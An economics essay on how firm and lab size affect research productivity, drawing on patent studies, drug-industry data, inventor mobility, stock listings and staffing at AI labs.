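If R&D spending is proportional to sales, one firm with $10 billion in sales spends about as much as ten firms with $1 billion each. Technical progress would be the same in both cases if a research dollar produced as much in a large firm as in a small one.

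### Patents per dollar

The typical firm in the 1976 data that did R&D and applied for patents filed about two successful applications for every million dollars of R&D. The range was enormous, from one patent per seven million dollars to ninety per million. Firms with sales below $100 million did 3.8% of the R&D and received 5.7% of the patents, so they got about half as many again per dollar as the rest. (The text gives these shares for firms below $10 million, but the table of firm sizes shows that they fit the higher limit.)

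Patents per dollar of research spending fell quickly with size among the smallest programmes, stayed nearly constant from about $2 million to about $100 million a year, and seemed to fall again beyond that. Bound and colleagues' four statistical methods gave different results over much of the range, but at $100 million all four implied that 10% more R&D brought only about 6% or 7% more patents. If that rate held while a firm doubled its spending, its patents per dollar would fall by 18–25%.

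The high yield of the smallest firms may be partly due to which firms are in the database. It includes nearly all large firms, but a small firm gets in only if it interests investors, and having invented something helps. Suppose a hundred start-ups each spend $1 million, and twenty of them get five patents each while the others get none. Together they produce one patent per million dollars. If only the successful twenty enter the database, small firms appear to produce five per million. A large firm that paid for a hundred similar projects would appear to produce only one per million, because its spending on failed projects is counted too.

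In the 1982 version of the study, Bound and colleagues called their conclusion about small firms "highly tentative", partly because they compared R&D and patent applications from a single year. A small firm that spent heavily last year and little this year would seem to have produced its patents with very little R&D, whereas spending at a large firm with many projects usually varies less from year to year.

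Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr (2018) used data on all firms in the United States, not just listed ones, and Clancy and Dyèvre report that patents per employee also fell steeply as firms grew. But patents per employee can fall because a smaller share of the staff does research, even if each researcher invents just as much. Most employees of a large manufacturer work in factories, sales or administration, while a young technology firm may consist almost entirely of engineers.

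### Whether patenting habits explain the gap

Patent counts may understate small firms' lead in inventions per dollar of research spending, because large firms seem more inclined to patent what they invent. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2022) analysed a government survey of more than 40,000 American firms, conducted between 2008 and 2015. Among firms with annual sales above $1 billion, 69% rated patents as somewhat or very important, compared with 24% of firms with sales below $10 million. The difference persisted among firms in the same sector and year.

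However, firms that value patents don't patent every kind of invention. Process innovations, which are better ways of making or delivering something, are easier to keep secret than products, which any competitor can buy and take apart. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy and Dyèvre cite a 1994 survey of about 1,500 manufacturing laboratories, in which 35% of respondents considered patents effective for protecting new products but only 23% for new processes. They also cite two studies, one using the wording of patents and the other a government R&D survey, which found that larger firms put a larger share of their effort into processes. Patent counts therefore miss a larger share of inventions at large firms than at small ones. They would also miss much of an AI lab's work, since a cheaper way to train a model is a process innovation.

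Large firms also file patents that lead to no product. In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023) matched the patents of consumer-goods companies to the products they sold. The link between additional patents and new products was about half as strong among firms in the top fifth by sales as among those in the bottom fifth. According to the study's economic model, 62% of an average firm's patents and 84% of the largest firms' patents serve to deter competitors and never lead to a product. By this measure, patent counts overstate what large firms achieve. But they also miss processes that firms keep secret, so it is hard to tell whether they overstate or understate large firms' achievements overall.

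### Counting products instead

Two older studies counted innovations from published reports instead of patents. Acs and Audretsch (1987) used a government database of new products, processes and services mentioned in 100 technology, engineering and trade journals in 1982. Josh Lerner (2006) searched the *Wall Street Journal* for new financial products and services. Clancy and Dyèvre report that larger firms had fewer innovations per employee and per dollar of sales in Acs and Audretsch's study, and fewer relative to their assets in Lerner's. Acs and Audretsch stressed that large firms did better in some industries. Journalists probably pay more attention to large banks than to small ones, so biased coverage is unlikely to explain Lerner's result. But neither source would include internal improvements that firms never announced.

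Argente and colleagues used more complete data, from shop scanners, on the products of about 35,000 firms between 2006 and 2015. Within each product category, firms in the top fifth by sales launched about 16 new products a year for every 100 they already sold, and firms in the bottom fifth launched about twice as many per 100. The study's introduction gives a narrower gap, with about 14 new products per 100 existing ones at large firms and 20 at small firms, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

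Many new products are only a new size or flavour of an old one. The researchers therefore gave more weight to products with new attributes that customers seemed to value, judging by prices and sales. With this adjustment, the largest fifth of firms launched the equivalent of 3 new products per 100 existing ones, a rate 75% lower than that of the smallest fifth. Clancy and Dyèvre compare the very smallest firms with the very largest on the same chart and put the difference at more than 80%.

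The study divides new products by existing products, so neither rate measures the yield of research. Suppose a firm with ten products employs three developers and launches three new products, while a firm with 1,000 products employs 160 developers and launches 160. The launch rate is 30% at the small firm and 16% at the large one, although both launch one product per developer.

### Smaller steps

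The adjusted figures also illustrate the third regularity, that large firms tend to make more incremental improvements. Akcigit and Kerr found another sign of this in patent citations. When firms that filed a single patent in 1995 cited recent patents, 9% of those citations were to their own earlier work. The share was 17% for firms that filed two to five patents, and nearly a third for those that filed more than a hundred. A firm with many patents will cite itself more often by chance, but this explained only part of the difference. Larger firms also devoted a smaller share of their R&D spending to lines of business where they had no revenue yet.

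Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) found in *Ideas and Firm Dynamics* that the average number of inventors on a patent levels off at about three as firms grow, because large firms divide their inventors into small groups. Wu and his co-authors linked larger teams to less disruptive papers, but the patent evidence doesn't support the idea that big firms make small improvements because they use big teams.

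A more likely reason is that a new product can destroy the profits of an old one. Suppose an established firm earns $80 million a year from a product, and a better version would earn $100 million but replace it. A newcomer that develops the better version gains $100 million a year, while the established firm would gain only $20 million. If development costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer would profit from it. Economists call this the replacement effect, an idea that goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that it may have led Google to underinvest in chatbots, which threatened its income from search advertising.

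But if the established firm expects a newcomer to succeed, it stands to lose the $80 million it already earns, so it has a strong reason to develop the product first, patent the idea or buy the newcomer. In any of these cases, a large firm's record reflects decisions about what to sell as well as its researchers' abilities.

### Why a low yield can be worth paying for

Large firms spend as much of their revenue on research as small firms do, which is puzzling if they get so little for it. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, accept that R&D productivity falls with firm size but reject the common conclusion that size brings no advantage in research. They argue that cost spreading makes weaker projects worth funding at a larger firm.

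An example shows how this can produce the first two regularities together. Suppose every firm in an industry can choose from the same list of $1 million projects. The best project cuts production costs by 1% for one year, the second best by half of 1%, the third by a third of 1%, and so on. A firm funds every project that at least pays for itself.

For a firm with production costs of $400 million a year, the fourth project saves exactly $1 million and the fifth saves $800,000, so the firm stops at four. A firm ten times as large can continue to the fortieth project, which cuts its costs by just 0.025%.

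| | One small firm | One large firm | Ten small firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | $400 million | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| R&D spending | $4 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Cut in production costs | 2.08% | 4.28% | 2.08% |
| Cut per $1 million of R&D | 0.52 points | 0.11 points | 0.05 points |
| Money saved | $8.3 million | $171 million | $83 million |
| Money saved per dollar of R&D | $2.08 | $4.28 | $2.08 |

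Both firms spend 1% of their production costs on R&D. The large firm gets about a fifth as much technical improvement per dollar, and most of its projects are minor. Yet its researchers are just as good, and its first four projects turn out exactly as well as the small firm's. Splitting the large firm into ten small ones would raise each firm's measured yield to 0.52 points, but it would halve the total savings, because all ten would pay for the same four projects and none would try the other 36.

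The example assumes that firms can't sell their results. If they could, one small firm might carry out the fifth project and license the method to the other nine. In *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper suggest that process innovations are harder to sell on their own than product innovations, and do less to help a firm grow. The return on process research should therefore depend more on how much the firm already produces. This fits the evidence that larger firms devote more of their R&D to processes. It also makes cost spreading a weaker explanation for the low rate of new products at large consumer-goods companies, where the replacement effect may matter more.

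The example also leaves out a possible advantage of small firms. Ten separate managements might draw up ten different lists, so one of them might pursue a promising project that the managers of a single large firm would all overlook.

Cost spreading can lower a firm's average yield without any waste, but large firms may still waste some of their spending. If bureaucracy made the large firm's first four projects 20% less effective, its yield per dollar would fall a little further, and an economist with only the totals couldn't tell why. To separate the two explanations, the economist would need records of similar projects at firms of different sizes.

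### Drug research

Drug companies keep such records because they usually run a separate research programme for each type of disease. In *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn (1993) obtained internal data on individual programmes at ten major companies. They found no increasing returns to scale for whole firms or single programmes, meaning that doubling a programme, for example, did not more than double its results.

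They did find that a programme benefited from being part of a larger and more varied research effort. Programmes could share fixed costs, use knowledge from each other's work, and make better use of discoveries from elsewhere, including competitors' discoveries. For example, chemists who learn how to get one type of molecule into the bloodstream may help colleagues working on a different disease.

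The two researchers' 1996 version was more favourable to large firms. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Scale, scope, and spillovers*, figures for whole firms still showed no benefit from size, but programmes at larger and more diversified firms were significantly more productive. Most of the advantage came from having a variety of programmes, not simply from spending more.

Company-wide totals can hide a large firm's advantage if large firms also take on harder problems. Suppose each research programme costs $10 million. A small company's only programme, on heart disease, produces four patents. A large company's heart programme produces five, but its programme on a more difficult disease, which the small company never attempted, produces three. Both companies average four patents per programme, even though the large one did better on the only problem they shared.

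This is some of the best evidence that a large organisation can make the same kind of research more productive. But all ten companies were already large, so the evidence is little help in judging whether a company of 50 people does better or worse than one of 5,000. It is also stronger for adding different programmes than for enlarging existing ones, so a lab that puts twice as many people on one problem shouldn't expect the same benefit.

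Patents are also far removed from what drug companies want, which is medicines they can sell. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) used project records from 12 American-owned companies, grouped into three sizes by drug sales, and found that the R&D cost per approved drug fell with firm size. But the groups averaged only four companies each, so one firm with an unusually good or bad record could noticeably change its group's result.

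Kettler (2001), in *Consolidation and Competition*, considered it unclear whether larger drug companies were more effective at R&D. One contributor to the debate argued that they had important advantages of scale and variety, but another, who analysed data, found significant economies only in marketing. Drug companies that were merging were also signing more deals with small biotechnology firms, so they evidently didn't expect their own laboratories to produce everything they needed.

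Luck makes the results of a merger hard to judge, because one or two drugs might make the merged company look brilliant or hopeless for a decade. Only 30% of the drugs launched in the early 1980s earned back the average cost of R&D. If each drug has an independent 30% chance of doing so, a company that launches two has a 49% chance that neither will, while one that launches twenty has less than a 0.1% chance that none will. A large company can therefore survive failures that would ruin a small one, even if its researchers are no more productive.

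More recent evidence comes from takeovers of small companies. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed experimental drugs after an established firm bought them. As Clancy and Dyèvre recount, buyers were more likely to abandon a drug immediately if it overlapped with something they already had. So a small firm's output can fall after a takeover because the new owner wants it to, rather than through the clumsy interference by managers that Williamson's argument about selective intervention would suggest. The study compares overlapping drugs with other acquired drugs, so it can't detect a loss that affects both groups equally, and it doesn't show whether takeovers in general make researchers less productive.

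### From research dollars to researchers

Patents per dollar can fall more steeply with firm size than patents per researcher do. Suppose a large firm spends 25% more on each researcher than a small one, because it pays higher salaries or buys better equipment. If researchers at both firms invent equally often, the large firm gets 20% fewer patents per dollar. Bound and colleagues note that much of the earlier work counted R&D employees instead of spending. Frederic Scherer found in 1965 that patents rose in proportion to the number of R&D employees, with only a hint of diminishing returns at the firms that had the most.

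Kim and colleagues have much larger and more recent data, covering American patents filed between 1976 and 2018. They compared each firm with itself as its number of inventors changed, which removes lasting differences between firms. Where relatively few patents came from teams, the number of patents grew as the number of inventors to the power 0.76, so a firm that doubled its inventors would get 69% more patents, or 15% fewer per inventor. Where most patents came from teams, the exponent was about 0.80 before 2000 and 0.83 afterwards.

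These exponents resemble the parallelisation exponent, λ, and are close to the 0.65 to 0.8 that the open-source studies imply. But they are sensitive to how output and inventors are measured. The basic exponent drops to 0.58 when citations are used instead of patents. It is only 0.35 with employment histories from LinkedIn profiles, which include the years when inventors don't successfully patent anything. The main data leave those years out.

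The delay between hiring an inventor and filing a patent could explain part of this last drop. Someone who joins a firm in March will seldom have a patent application ready by December. The estimates compare inventors and patents in the same year, so they would show diminishing returns in a firm that is hiring even if every newcomer eventually became as productive as the existing staff. A firm might also hire more inventors because its old line of research is yielding less.

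Comparing different firms gives the opposite result. Firms with more inventors had more patents per inventor, at least up to about 200 inventors. One explanation in the study is that inventors in larger firms have more potential partners to choose from. In its estimates for 2000 to 2018, an inventor's best match is about 18% more productive in a firm with ten times as many inventors. Another explanation is that firms that are good at research for other reasons can afford to hire more people, as successful British university departments could.

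The two results are compatible. If better-run firms grow larger, large firms can have a higher average output per inventor while each additional inventor adds less than that average. So even if the largest labs publish the most results per person, it doesn't follow that a lab would raise its output per person by doubling its staff.

Concentrating inventors in large firms may also reduce the field's total innovation, even if every large firm uses its own inventors well. The model by Kim and colleagues assumes, based on another study, that small firms create an unusually large amount of knowledge that others can use. Under that assumption, the concentration of inventors left total innovative output 13% below its potential after 2000, compared with 4% before.

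Even the counts of inventors don't adjust for differences in ability. If the most able people prefer small firms, patents per inventor will be lower at large firms even if joining one makes nobody less productive. Following the same people as they change employers removes much of this problem.

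## Pay, effort and the movement of talent

A large firm may get less from each researcher because people work less hard there, or because the people who join and stay would achieve less anywhere. Better incentives might recover the lost effort in the first case, but in the second, reorganising the work won't make the researchers more able.

Hiring the best candidates first can, by itself, produce a parallelisation exponent, λ, well below 1. Suppose a lab's first 100 researchers each find 2 useful improvements a year, the next 100 find 1.5 each, and the next 200 find 1 each. Even if nobody works less or gets in anyone's way as the lab grows, output per researcher falls from 2 to 1.375. Quadrupling the staff multiplies total output by only 2.75, which implies a λ of 0.73.

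A second lab has 400 equally able people. Each would find 2 improvements a year in a lab of 100, but weaker incentives in the larger lab reduce this to 1.375. Its yearly totals match the first lab's.

| | Later hires are less able | Everyone works less in a large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher in a lab of 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Output per researcher in a lab of 400 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Total output of the lab of 400 | 550 | 550 |
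| Total output if it splits into four separate labs | 550 | 800 |
| Output of one of the first 100 researchers after the lab has grown | 2 | 1.375 |

The last row shows why economists follow individual researchers. If the lab judged candidates badly, its first hires would include some of the weaker ones, so the decline from selection would also be smaller.

### Engineers in large and small firms

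Rasmusen and Zenger had argued that small employers can tie pay to results more efficiently, and so get more effort and more capable staff. Zenger (1994), in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, tested this with data from 912 current and former engineers of two large high-technology companies. The results generally supported the theory. Small firms tied pay more closely to performance, attracted and kept more able and skilled engineers, and got more effort from them.

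Including former employees allows a comparison between people who stayed at a large company and people who left it. The two groups share part of their work history, but they may still differ in ambition. Where the measures rely on engineers' own answers, people who moved to a start-up may also exaggerate how hard they work there.

If small firms attract the abler engineers, part of their higher output per head comes from talent that large firms lose. Breaking up large firms would improve incentives but wouldn't increase the number of able engineers. Zenger and Lazzarini (2004), in *Compensating for innovation*, also asked whether small firms' incentives attract talent as well as motivate effort, studying R&D engineers in Silicon Valley and along Route 128, a technology corridor near Boston. Engineers in such places can change employers without moving house, so they probably sort themselves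 between firms more than engineers elsewhere do.

However, small employers don't always pay differently from large ones. In *Does the Size of the Organization Affect Compensation Strategies?*, Day expected small businesses to tie more of their employees' pay to results, but found no difference in pay level or structure between the small and large businesses in a sample of 148 successful ones. The sample wasn't limited to research, where effort is especially hard to observe.

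Large firms can also strengthen incentives if they can measure each person's work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear studied a large car-window installer that switched from hourly wages to payment per job in 1994 and 1995. Productivity rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what the analysis held constant. Even this gain reflects both effort and selection, because payment per job also attracts fast workers.

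Research results are harder to count than physical output such as windscreens, but a firm can still tie the pay of its research leaders to performance. Lerner and Wulf found that firms whose heads of research had more performance-related pay were more innovative. Causation may partly run the other way, since a firm with promising research has more reason to offer such pay.

Large firms hold back partly because employees compare their pay. *Internal and Market Pay References In Firms* cites Zenger's work as part of the evidence that companies try to limit the harm from these comparisons by narrowing pay differences and weakening incentives. In a company of thousands, one exceptional offer can prompt hundreds of people to ask for the same, whereas a start-up with ten employees has few comparisons to manage.

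Weaker short-term incentives aren't always bad for research. In a laboratory experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* found that people explored more when their pay rewarded long-term success and did not penalise early failure. A large lab that can afford three years of failed experiments may be better able to offer this kind of pay than a start-up that will run out of money in a year.

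### Who leaves to found a company

American data suggest that founders come more often from small firms than from large ones, although the popular story is of frustrated employees leaving big companies to pursue ideas their managers ignored. *Spawning* (Foss, 2008) quotes an early draft by Daniel Elfenbein, Barton Hamilton and Todd Zenger, which found that about two-thirds of the ventures scientists and engineers started between 1995 and 2001 had founders who came straight from firms with fewer than 100 employees, and that these ventures performed better than those of founders from larger firms.

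The published version of *The Small Firm Effect and the Entrepreneurial Spawning of Scientists and Engineers* (Elfenbein, Hamilton and Zenger, 2010) considers four explanations for why scientists and engineers who work in small firms are more likely to start their own. People who like autonomy may choose small firms first and self-employment later. Small firms may attract people of different ability. Their employees may give up less by leaving, or may learn more of the skills that a founder needs. The study found that a taste for autonomy explains part of the pattern.

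*Fire in the belly?*, which covers more than 10,000 American scientists and engineers, also found that people in start-ups and established firms differ in how much they care about money and other aspects of a job. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Top scientists, engineers choose startups over tech behemoths*, some highly able technical workers prefer start-ups for the autonomy and interesting work rather than the pay.

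If people choose the kind of firm that suits them, their output there is not a safe guide to what other people would achieve in the same kind of firm. An engineer who hates meetings might lose half their output on joining a large company, while a colleague who enjoys narrow specialisation might lose nothing. Engineers who hate meetings will usually stay away, so the output lost by people who do join large firms probably understates what others would lose if they were forced to join.

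### Inventors hired by old and young firms

*Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) links American patents to employment records for about 760,000 inventors. It compares inventors who joined firms no more than five years old with those who joined incumbents, defined as firms at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees.

They paired people who changed jobs in the same quarter and sector and had similar output in each of the four years before the move. If several people matched, they chose the one closest in age and earlier output. They then followed each pair for four years after the year of the move.

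| Outcome after the move | Incumbent hires compared with young-firm hires |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications | 6% lower |
| Citations | 11.9% lower |
| Citations per application | 11.3% lower |
| Share of citations to the employer's own patents | 37.7% higher |

The comparison with people who joined young firms is essential because the sample includes only inventors with some recent output, so many of them changed jobs after an unusually good period. Patent applications by those who joined young firms fell by about 0.13 a year, from an average of 0.61. Applications by those who joined incumbents fell by only 0.04 more. A study of only the people who joined incumbents would have found a drop of roughly 27% and might have attributed all of it to the employer.

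The gap is also small relative to the difference in size. If the incumbents were typically 100 times as large as the young firms, a 12% loss of citations per person would correspond to a λ of about 0.97. That figure leaves out any effect newcomers have on their colleagues. It also leaves out any difference in ability between early and late hires, because the pairs had similar records. But it suggests that simply working for a large, old firm reduces an inventor's output much less than an exponent of 0.7 would imply.

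Akcigit and Goldschlag don't describe their estimates as causal. Of two inventors with the same record, the one who is running out of ideas may prefer the better-paid job at an incumbent. Some other explanations fit the data poorly. Promotion out of the laboratory doesn't explain the gap, because inventors at incumbents were less likely to be managers than those at young firms (23% compared with 31%). The results were similar among people who stayed with the new employer, and the loss of output was no larger for older inventors than for younger ones.

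Their own explanation is the replacement effect, rather than laziness or bureaucracy. In the earlier example, a new product was worth $50 million a year to a newcomer after development costs, and would destroy an established firm's profit of $80 million. The established firm could outbid the newcomer by paying the inventor $60 million, shelve the idea and still keep $20 million. The inventor would earn more and produce less, as in the data. The same pattern could arise if large firms pay more and have slower procedures, so it doesn't prove that firms hire people to keep them idle.

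The study also compares firms by both age and size, so a lab founded five years ago would count as young even if it had 5,000 employees. According to Akcigit and Goldschlag, the patents with the highest impact come from firms that are both large and young. Part of the loss at incumbents may therefore come from having old products to protect, which a growing lab doesn't acquire just by hiring.

### What happens after a stock-market listing

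Selling shares to the public changes a company's incentives without immediately changing its size. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared American firms that completed a listing with firms that applied for one but withdrew. A longer draft with the same title (Bernstein, 2011) gives the sample as 1,488 completed and 323 withdrawn listings between 1985 and 2003. The two groups had similar size, age, research spending and patent records when they applied.

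Firms with better prospects might still be more likely to go ahead, so Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ share index during the two months after each application. Firms often withdraw when the market falls, which has little to do with their own research.

Suppose firms that apply to list on the stock market just before it falls are 11 percentage points less likely to list than other applicants from the same year, and their later patents receive 4.4% more citations. If the market fall affects citations only through the decision to list, the 11-point difference in listing must account for the whole difference in citations. Listing therefore lowers citations by 4.4% ÷ 0.11, or 40%.

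Bernstein's published estimate is also a fall of about 40% in citations per patent over five years. The number of patents didn't change, so researchers probably didn't just work fewer hours. They seem to have moved towards safer projects. The draft found that listed firms concentrated their patents in a narrower range of technologies.

The method multiplies a small difference by about nine in this example, so it would also magnify any other effect of the market on research. In the draft, a plain comparison of firms that listed and firms that withdrew showed no difference in citations. The result therefore depends on the market movements being a fair natural experiment. Bernstein provides some evidence that they are. Market movements after a firm had decided didn't predict its later innovation, and firms hit by a large market fall looked much like others that applied in the same year. This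 makes the causal case stronger than in the study of inventors who changed jobs, although the estimate applies only to firms whose decision depended on the market.

The draft also followed individual inventors and found signs of both causes of lower output. Among those who stayed at listed firms, citations per patent fell by 48%, after adjusting for their earlier record. Inventors at listed firms were 18% more likely to leave. Before the listing, the leavers' patents had been cited more than the stayers', whereas at withdrawn firms the stayers' patents had been cited more. Listed firms replaced some of the lost talent, and the newcomers' patents received more citations than the stayers'.

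An inventor who becomes rich and owns a smaller share of the next discovery has less reason to take on a hard problem. But Bernstein found more support for another explanation, that managers change their behaviour. Managers who fear for their jobs may choose projects that are easy to explain to shareholders. Where the chief executive also chaired the board, and so was harder to remove, citations fell less and inventors were less likely to leave. That evidence is only suggestive, because firms don't choose their chairs at random.

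In *IPOs and Innovation*, a 2012 summary, Bernstein warned against concluding that stock markets harm innovation overall. The prospect of a listing may encourage people to start companies, and listed firms use the money they raise to buy technology from others. Patents from acquired companies made up almost a third of the listed firms' portfolios within five years of listing.

### Shares and mission at AI labs

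Many AI researchers hold shares in their employer. Each may own a smaller percentage of a larger lab, but the same discovery is also worth more to a larger company, so free riding need not get worse as a lab grows. For example, a researcher who owns 0.01% of a lab worth $1 trillion gains $10,000 from an improvement that adds $100 million to its value. Someone who owns 1% of a start-up worth $100 million gains the same amount from an improvement that adds $1 million.

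The incentives still differ, because the researcher at the large lab already owns $100 million in shares and may not care much about another $10,000. A 1% fall in the share price would cost them $1 million, a hundred times what they gained from the improvement. Shares in a very large lab therefore give researchers a good reason to stay until they can sell them, but do little to reward any particular piece of work.

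Belief in a mission doesn't have this weakness. In the earlier free-riding model, each of n people chooses effort 1/n. If they also value the lab's total output for its own sake, at half its worth, they each choose 0.5 + 1/n. Each person's effort is then 0.6 in a lab of ten and 0.501 in a lab of a thousand. Beyond the first few dozen people, total effort grows almost in proportion to headcount, so λ is close to 1.

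This protection depends on whom the lab hires. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about recruits who come for the money instead of the mission. If later recruits care less about the mission, average effort falls as the lab grows, even if existing staff work as hard as before.

Comparisons between colleagues also constrain what a lab can pay. When Meta made enormous offers to researchers at rival labs in 2025, according to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match them because doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. A lab that sticks to this rule avoids resentment but will lose some of the people competitors value most.

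Anthropic's listing in November 2026 will eventually test Bernstein's findings. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected many employees to become millionaires or even billionaires. In Bernstein's draft, the difference in patent quality became significant only from the second year after a listing, so departures in the first few weeks will reveal little about research output. AI labs also differ from the firms in that study because they can sell a better model within months and shareholders may reward ambitious research.

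### Departures from AI labs

Retention figures don't suggest that large labs are unable to keep people. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives estimates by the investment firm SignalFire of the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at each company two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. DeepMind was larger and older than Anthropic but kept almost the same share.

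More recent figures are less favourable to DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about 2. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

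These ratios reflect a lab's growth as much as its employees' loyalty. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 a year, and one hires 1,000 while the other hires 200, their ratios of hires to departures are 10 and 2, although their employees are equally likely to leave. The ratios also depend on which jobs an analyst counts. SignalFire's figure for engineers at Anthropic in 2025 was only 2.68, according to OODA Loop.

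Some of the losses at DeepMind look smaller on closer inspection. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shape of proteins, had left. The paper appeared in 2021, so about 11% left each year, close to the rate that SignalFire's retention figure implies for the lab's new hires. Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models, because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But if two people join for each one who leaves, the number of specialists is still rising, because 200 joiners include about 31 of them and 100 leavers include about 19.

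Current and former employees told Nolan about low morale, lucrative offers from competitors and the appeal of shares in labs that had not yet gone public. Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to improving its Gemini models, and the lab had made it harder to publish. This fits the evidence that scientists choose where to work based on how much autonomy they want. But these changes may have little to do with size, since a small lab that needs income can narrow its research just as sharply.

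Small labs lose people too. Axios reports that four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab left within a year. One said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She reportedly went back to OpenAI. Departures can interrupt projects and take away unwritten knowledge. A move between labs is a smaller loss to the field than to the lab left behind, because the researcher keeps working and may save the new employer from repeating old mistakes.

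The need for computing power may reverse the pattern that Zenger found among engineers. According to Axios, top researchers care about access to compute, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach. A large lab can usually offer more chips, which gives it an advantage in hiring that a large electronics company didn't have in the 1990s. That advantage shrinks when new labs raise enough money. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

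## What has happened inside AI labs

AI labs have grown quickly while competing for researchers. Since early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have more than doubled their staff in an average year, far above the 30% annual growth that Victor Vyssotsky thought a large software project could absorb.

### Headcounts

The technology news site The Information reported that during 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees, Anthropic from 85 to 300 and the smaller developer Cohere from 150 to 275. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's stock-market prospectus.

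Labs rarely publish their number of researchers separately from total staff. Alphabet doesn't give a figure for Google DeepMind, but Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 contributors. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, counted the people listed as authors on papers from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Caixin (2025) gives total staff for another Chinese lab, Zhipu (now Z.ai).

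| Lab | Date | All staff | Research staff, or the nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | – |
| | Later in 2023 | 770 | – |
| | Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | – |
| | March 2026 | About 4,500 | – |
| | End of 2026 (reported plan) | About 8,000 | – |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | – |
| | Later in 2023 | 300 | – |
| | September 2026 | 5,300 | – |
| Google DeepMind | July 2025 | – | Over 3,000 contributors to Gemini 2.5 |
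| Meta | October 2025 | About 78,000 | Just under 3,000 in the AI division |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | – | 223 authors of papers |
| | 2026 | – | 356 authors of papers |
| Z.ai | Early 2025 | Nearly 1,000 | – |
| | Mid-2025 | About 800 | – |
| | September 2026 | – | Hundreds of researchers |

Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in an average year. If a lab triples in a year and nobody leaves, two-thirds of its people have been there less than a year. Part of any drop in output per person may therefore fade once hiring slows, as on the software projects Brooks described.

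Total staff is also a poor guide to research staff. Tetley reports that OpenAI's new hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the expansion to a push to sell to businesses. Suppose a lab of 4,500 has 1,500 researchers and hires 3,500 people, 500 of them researchers. Its staff grows by 78% and its research staff by 33%. Even if the new researchers are as productive as the old ones, research output per employee falls by a quarter, because researchers now make up a quarter of the staff instead of a third.

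### An insider's account of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He wrote that everything breaks when a company grows that fast, including communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way it ships products.

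He also saw a lot of duplication. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one, and he came across about half a dozen libraries for tasks like managing queues. The libraries look like waste, because somebody has to maintain each one. The prototypes are harder to judge, because if nobody knew which design would work, building several and picking the best may have been worth the extra effort.

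The same account contains evidence that people in a large company can work like a small team. About 17 people built Codex in seven weeks. When they needed help from engineers who knew ChatGPT, two joined them the next day. An independent start-up of 17 could have moved just as fast, but it couldn't have borrowed experienced staff within a day, and it would have had to rent its AI model.

This is one person's recollection, mostly about building a product, but it suggests that OpenAI accepted duplicated work in exchange for letting people start projects without asking permission. A lab that required approval for each project would have had fewer duplicate libraries, but might have launched Codex later.

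### Meta's reorganisation

Meta's managers have argued more openly than most that their AI organisation was too big. The company's Llama models were among the most popular open models until Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In July Mark Zuckerberg told investors he had become more convinced that small, talented teams were best for frontier research.

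In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, leaving just under 3,000. Wang told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and that each person would have more responsibility and influence. The first reason is about coordination overhead, and the second is close to the economists' argument about free riding.

Meta made the cuts in its older research group and its product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab, the small new group building its main models, and kept recruiting for it. So as well as shrinking, the company was moving money and authority from one set of researchers to another.

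How much time a division saves by shrinking from about 3,500 people to 2,900 depends on who leaves. The cut reduces the number of possible pairs of people by 31%, but nobody in a division that size talks to everyone else. Removing 600 people who work on separate products would hardly affect the group that trains the main model, whereas removing just 20 who sit in on all that group's decisions might speed it up a lot.

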